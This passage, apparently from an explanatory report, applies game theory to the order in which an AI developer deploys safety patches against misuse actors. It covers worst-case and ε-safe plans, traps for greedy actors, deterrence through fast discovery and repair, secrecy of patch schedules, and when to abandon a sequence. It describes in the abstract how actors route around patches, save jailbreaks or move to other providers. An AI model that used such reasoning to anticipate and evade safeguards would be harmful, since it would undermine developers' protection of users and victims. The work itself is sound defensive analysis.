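| P, then Q if they went to B or R if they went to C | 9 | 11 |
| R, then Q | 10 | 10 |

If the population is strategic with probability $\pi$, the contingent plan has an expected total of $9 + 2\pi$. It beats R then Q when $\pi$ is below one half.

This doesn't help much with a mixed population. If 40 per cent of the actors are strategic, the developer sees 60 per cent using B and 40 per cent using C, and must choose one patch for both groups. Q is the better choice, but it brings the total to 10.2, so the developer should have started with R. The break-even share is still one third. It rises to one half only if the developer can apply Q to the accounts using B and R to those using C, which safety training can't do.

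### Limiting the cost of a wrong model

A developer that doesn't trust its estimate of $q$ can fall back on the worst-case plan. It computes this plan backwards from the last round, as before, but replaces the greedy move with the most damaging one:

$$W_t(j, D) = \min_{a \notin D}\ \max_{i \in N(j)} \bigl[\,u_i(D') + W_{t+1}(i, D')\bigr], \qquad W_{T+1} = 0.$$

Here $N(j)$ contains method $j$ and every method that actors can reach from it in one round. In the example, actors can gain at most 11 if the developer starts with P, 15 if it starts with Q and 10 if it starts with R. The worst-case plan therefore starts with R.

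Sandholm notes that this approach is safe in a two-player zero-sum game. If a fraud costs its victims far more than it earns the actors, the developer should replace $u$ with the harm to victims. Otherwise the plan limits the actors' gains but not the victims' losses.

Between the worst-case plan and full trust in the model lies the *ε-safe response*. Let $W(s)$ be the most that actors could gain against plan $s$, and let $W^*$ be the smallest value of $W(s)$ that any plan achieves. A plan is ε-safe if

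$$W(s) \le W^* + \varepsilon.$$

The developer chooses ε, the extra loss it is willing to risk, and then picks the ε-safe plan that does best against its model of the actors. In the example, $W^*$ is 10, so the plan P then Q requires an ε of at least 2. The contingent plan requires an ε of only 1 and does equally well against greedy actors, so a developer that can see where actors go has no reason to commit to Q in advance.

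The limit applies to each problem separately, so a developer that accepts an ε of 1 on ten similar problems could lose 10 in total. It also applies to experiments, because deploying P just to see who goes to B already risks a loss of 1. In *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026), every plan has to respect the same worst-case limit, including plans meant to learn about the opponent.

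Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, enforce such a limit by checking each strategy before using it. Their program, which plays small card and dice games, models its opponent, computes a counter-strategy, and calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against that strategy. If the amount exceeds the limit, the program discards the strategy. In 36,000 test hands, no strategy broke the limit. When they instead mixed a full counter-strategy into safe play without this check, the amount a perfect opponent could win reached 13.6 times the limit in one poker game.

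The check doesn't use the model of the opponent, so an error in that model can reduce the program's winnings but can't break the limit. But the check does need the correct rules of the game. Poker players know every legal move, whereas a developer knows only the attack methods on its map. If the map is missing a method, the true worst case may be far above $W^* + \varepsilon$.

Another compromise is to assume that the opponent follows the model with some probability and otherwise does the most damaging thing possible. The formula $9 + 3q$ is a simple case. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes how to extend the idea to games with several opponents, each with a separate probability. Against one opponent whose play was slightly wrong in many places, Li and Huang found that giving the model a weight of one half captured 46 per cent of the possible gain, with 6 per cent of the exposure of a full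 counter-attack. The three-method example has too few plans to allow such a favourable trade-off.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Sandholm's proposal also mentions a way to exploit an opponent without expecting to do worse overall than the worst-case plan. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), earlier work had conjectured that this was impossible, but Ganzfried and Sandholm found several methods that do it. The planner begins with worst-case play and keeps a running total of *gifts*, the value its opponent has lost through mistakes. It then risks no more than that total.

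Suppose the developer starts with R, and the actors take a round to notice. They gain 2 at A and then 5 at C, for a total of 7, which is 3 less than the worst case of 10. That margin lets the developer risk P then Q on the next problem of the same kind. Even if the actors turn out to be strategic and gain 12, the total over both problems is 19, still below the 20 that two worst-case plans would allow.

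However, greedy actors who notice R at once will go to C and gain exactly 10. They make no mistake against the worst-case plan, so the developer makes no gains that it could then risk. Their greed hurts them only after the developer has started with P, and the developer has no earlier gains to cover that risk. A developer that insists on this form of safety would therefore never try the trap on them.

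Gifts are also hard to measure outside a card game. The developer may record a gift when an actor's activity falls, even though the actor has moved the same work to another provider. The accounts combine losses that fall on different people. A gift from spammers doesn't compensate the victims of a later fraud, and no number of such gifts would justify the risk of helping someone with a weapon.

### Actors who see a few steps ahead

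Many actors probably lie somewhere between greedy and fully strategic. Kroer and Sandholm studied how hard it is to compute the best strategy for a planner to commit to against such opponents. The strategy can be computed quickly if the opponent has lookahead 1, always knows her exact position in the game, and breaks ties either by a fixed rule or against the planner. If any of these conditions fails, the problem is NP-hard.

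If the opponent breaks ties in the planner's favour, no fast method can guarantee more than seven eighths of the best possible result, unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions. Misuse actors also rarely meet the second condition, because they can't be sure which patches are in force. Planning may still be manageable for small maps. Kroer and Sandholm's program solved most versions of a poker game with 199 positions in under two seconds, but failed to solve one with 1,935 positions in two hours.

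The researchers also measured how much a planner can gain from a short-sighted opponent. In three-card Kuhn poker, a planner who moved first could exploit an opponent with lookahead 1, even when the opponent knew exactly what each position was worth in an equilibrium. With lookahead 2, the opponent did as well as a perfect player. When the researchers added random errors to those values, the planner gained more at either depth. In the larger game, lookahead 2 was much better than lookahead 1 when the errors were small, but about the same when they were large.

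So an actor who plans ahead but misjudges how well methods work may be as exploitable as a greedy one. But the planner in these experiments knew the opponent's mistaken scores, whereas a developer would have to guess them. Kroer and Sandholm report that a follow-up paper handles this uncertainty by planning for the worst case.

A developer can lure actors with lookahead 2 into a trap by scheduling the second patch just beyond what they can see, but this may not keep them there. In the three-method example, suppose the developer deploys P in round 1, nothing in round 2 and Q in round 3. In round 1, these actors compare 14 at B with 12 at C, so they go to B. Once Q arrives, their extra step of lookahead lets them see that they can go back to A for 2 and reach C for 6 in the next round. Greedy actors never go back to A because it gives them no more than B. Over four rounds, the actors with lookahead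 2 gain 7 + 7 + 2 + 6 = 22, compared with 20 if the developer had started with R.

Actors can also avoid a trap without expecting any further patches. In the case with methods A to E, after the developer has patched B and A, actors can either gain 6 a round at C, or gain nothing for one round at B and then 8 a round at E. Staying at C gives more over three rounds (18 against 16), but going to E gives more over five (32 against 30). Actors who look at least five rounds ahead therefore go to E.

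### Actors who learn from past payoffs

Actors may also choose actions based on what has worked so far. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied a planner who repeatedly plays the same game against a *no-regret* learner. In the long run, such a learner does about as well on average as if it had always played the best single action. They compared the planner's result with the *Stackelberg value* $V$, the most the planner could get per round by committing to one strategy, possibly a random one, when the opponent then plays its best response.

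They proved that the planner can get within any chosen margin of $V$ per round over a long enough game, provided the learner has no action that another action, or a mixture of other actions, always matches or beats. The planner doesn't need to know which learning rule the learner uses.

In three situations, the planner can't do better than $V$ in the long run:

- the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same number, as in a zero-sum game;
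- the learner has only two actions;
- the learner has *no swap regret*, meaning that replacing every use of one action with another would not have helped it noticeably.

Outside these situations, the planner can sometimes do much better against a *mean-based* learner, which nearly always plays the action with the best total record. In the following game from Deng and colleagues, each cell shows the planner's payoff and then the learner's.

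| Planner's action | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner wants the learner to choose Right while the planner plays Bottom. But a learner who expected Bottom more than half the time would choose Mid, so $V$ is only 0. The planner does better by playing Top for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and Bottom for the rest. During the first half, Left has the highest total payoff, so the learner plays it and the planner gets about 0. When the planner switches, Left starts losing 1 a round and soon falls behind Right, whose total stays at 0. Mid now gains 1 a round, but its total has fallen to −500 and doesn't get back to 0 until the last round. The learner therefore plays Right for most of the second half, and the planner averages almost 1 a round over the whole game.

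*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022), which extends the problem to learners with private information, attributes this kind of result to the learner's memory. Misuse actors might similarly avoid a method long after it has started working again. A developer could then temporarily lift a burdensome filter without many of them noticing. But the plan would fail as soon as someone posted that the method worked. The result for zero-sum games also rules out any lasting gain above $V$ when harm equals the actors' gain.

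A developer shouldn't assume that a plan tested against one learner will do as well against a group. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the planner gets less than the Stackelberg value. The planner still has a different guarantee, which allows for learners coordinating their responses through a common signal, as members of a forum might do by following the same post.

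The developer may also have to learn as it goes. *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri, 2023) considers a defender who keeps changing a system's configuration to make it harder for attackers to study. The defender doesn't know what the attackers want, and the attackers remember every earlier configuration. The natural measure of the defender's performance is *policy regret*, which compares its result with the result it would have had under one fixed configuration, given that the attackers would have behaved differently. Barth and colleagues' bound for reactive defence doesn't account for that change in behaviour.

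Viswanathan and colleagues cite a proof that no learning method can guarantee that average policy regret shrinks towards zero against attackers who remember, so they judged their own methods by experiment. On data from a public database of software flaws, their methods matched the best existing ones while using much less information about the attackers. The methods add random noise to the choice of configuration, which also makes the next choice harder to predict.

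### Making attack unprofitable

Strategic actors can be easier to deal with in one respect, because they stop if they expect an attack to take more effort than it is worth. Majumdar and Chavan use this in their Stackelberg game of discovery and repair, in which the attacker chooses how much effort $a$ to put into searching for a weakness.

Both sides are in a race to find the same weakness. The attacker finds it at rate $ra$, where $r$ is her discovery rate per unit of effort, and the developer finds it at rate $m$. If the developer wins, the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker wins, she gains $v$ per unit of time until the developer repairs the weakness, which takes $1/\mu$ on average, where $\mu$ is the repair rate. Each unit of effort costs her $c$ in advance. Her expected payoff is

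$$\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{ra}{ra+m} - ca.$$

The first small amount of effort brings in $vr/(m\mu)$ per unit and costs $c$, and further effort brings in less. So she makes no effort at all once

$$m\mu \ge \frac{vr}{c}.$$

If $v = 4$, $r = 1$ and $c = 1$, the threshold is 4. When the developer's two rates are both 1, the attacker's optimal effort is 1 and she wins the race half the time. If the developer doubles both rates or quadruples one of them, their product reaches 4 and she stops attacking. If the developer only doubles its discovery rate, she still attacks and wins 29 per cent of the time. Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers as an illustration and did not estimate them from real attacks.

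Stopping every attack may not be worth the money. Suppose the developer loses 8 for each unit of time the attacker can use the weakness, and pays 1.5 to raise the discovery rate by one unit and 2 to raise the repair rate by one unit. By Majumdar and Chavan's formulas, deterring the attacker costs at least 3.43. The plan with the lowest total cost, including the expected loss, costs 3.03 and leaves the attacker a one in three chance of success. If the developer counts only its own losses, the people harmed may well disagree with that choice.

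Deterrence works only on attackers who expect the developer to find and fix the flaw they exploit, while a trap works only on those who don't foresee the next patch. Publicity helps deterrence because attackers must know how fast the developer works to be discouraged, but a trap works best if nobody knows about it. A developer that faces both kinds of actor can use both approaches. Fast discovery also gives actors less reason to save a jailbreak for a later model.

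Neither approach solves displacement. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, an attacker who gives up gains nothing, but in practice she may attack a less careful provider. A trap at least gives her some reason to stay where she gains little. Deterrence is also harder against the most dangerous groups. If success is worth ten times as much to an attacker, the product of the two rates must be ten times as large.

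Other Stackelberg models of AI security concern different decisions. Han and Zhu use a game to plan replies within one conversation. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such games to decide which training data to audit, where to send human reviewers and which model should handle each task. It draws on earlier work that scheduled airport patrols and air marshals, and doesn't cover the order of patches.

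### What to keep unannounced

A strategic actor avoids a trap only if she expects the patch that closes it. Suppose P is in force, and she thinks Q will follow with probability $p$ and that otherwise no patch will. Over two rounds, B is worth $14 - 5p$ to her and C is worth 12, so she goes to B if $p$ is below 0.4, just as a greedy actor would. A developer that intends to use a trap should therefore keep the next patch and its date secret and avoid hinting that more patches are coming.

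The developer should not depend on keeping its plan secret. Staff leave, plans leak, and actors can learn from the developer's record, for instance if a patch on one method has always led to a patch on the next-best method two weeks later. Kim and colleagues argue that it is cautious to design a policy as if the attacker can see it, because a policy that survives partial leaks will probably do well without them. They also recommend random audits, since even a little leaked information helps an attacker get round a predictable pattern. For a patch sequence, the developer should calculate in advance how much a leak would raise the total. If the plan to patch P then Q leaks, the total rises from 9 to 12. If the plan to patch R then Q leaks, it stays at 10.

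Developers have to announce some patches in advance. Users need time to prepare documents for an identity check, and customers who build products on a model need time to adjust to new limits on tools. These patches are therefore poor choices for closing a trap, but the developer can usually deploy them first, provided it recalculates the rest of the sequence.

### What to check after each patch

Before each patch, the developer should write down where it expects the actors to go and what result would change its mind. The table lists both for the period after P.

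| What the developer finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Most actors are at B | Deploy Q |
| More than two thirds are at C | Deploy R instead of Q |
| Actors still gain much more than 2 at A | Check whether P has stopped working before deploying anything else |
| Actors use a method that isn't on the map | Stop, assess the new method and recalculate |
| Actors have disappeared | Ask other providers before counting this as a success |

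The two-thirds threshold comes from comparing the last round under each patch. If a share $s$ of the actors are at C, the average gain across all actors is $2 + 4s$ after Q and $4 + s$ after R, so Q is better when $s$ is below two thirds. The developer should avoid P as the first patch when the share is above one third, which is half that threshold. If it expected few strategic actors, started with P, and then finds half of all actors at C, starting with P was a mistake, but Q is still the better second patch.

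The developer has to correct this share for differences in how easily it detects each method. The number of attacks can also mislead the developer, because a rise in attempts after a patch may mean that the patch is working. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, with the same $v$, $r$, $c$ and repair rate as before, raising the developer's discovery rate from 0.25 to 1 makes the attacker increase her effort from 0.75 to 1, but her chance of success falls from 75 to 50 per cent.

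A developer that watches many signals will see false alarms. If it makes 30 independent checks, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 79 per cent. Li and Huang faced this problem with a program that watched 30 features of its opponent's play. They divided one 5 per cent error allowance among all 30 and used confidence intervals that remain valid however often the program checks the data. The program acted on a feature only when the whole interval lay clearly outside what worst-case play would produce. If it found no such feature, it went back to its safe strategy.

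The drawback of this caution is that, in a larger version of the poker game, short matches often ended before the program could confirm anything. A developer that tracks a dozen state-backed groups will usually be in the same position, and should keep to the worst-case plan for them. A group that fell for a trap when the stakes were low may have been pretending to be short-sighted, so its behavior is only weak evidence of what it would do when the stakes are high.

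### When to abandon the sequence

Card players can return to safe play with the next hand, but a developer has to continue from where its earlier patches left it. Once P is in force, the best the developer can guarantee against strategic actors is 11 rather than 10. When it abandons a sequence, it should compute a new worst-case plan from the patches now in force and the methods actors now use, because the original plan's remaining steps may no longer make sense.

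A delay to one patch can be enough reason to deploy another. Suppose the actors are at B, two rounds remain, and Q won't be ready until the second. If the developer waits for Q, the actors gain 7 + 2 = 9. If it deploys R now, they gain 4 + 4 = 8. With three rounds left and the same delay, they gain 11 if the developer waits and 12 if it deploys R, so waiting is better. The developer should therefore set a date in advance after which it will deploy the patch it has.

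The developer should also abandon the sequence if an earlier patch fails and can't be restored quickly, if a new model changes what the methods are worth, or if the losses use up the ε it allowed. Someone outside the team that designed the sequence should be able to make that decision, since the designers will be tempted to wait one more round for the trap to work. If actors start using an open method for something that could kill people, the developer should block that method at once with whatever patch it has, even if that ruins the rest of the plan.
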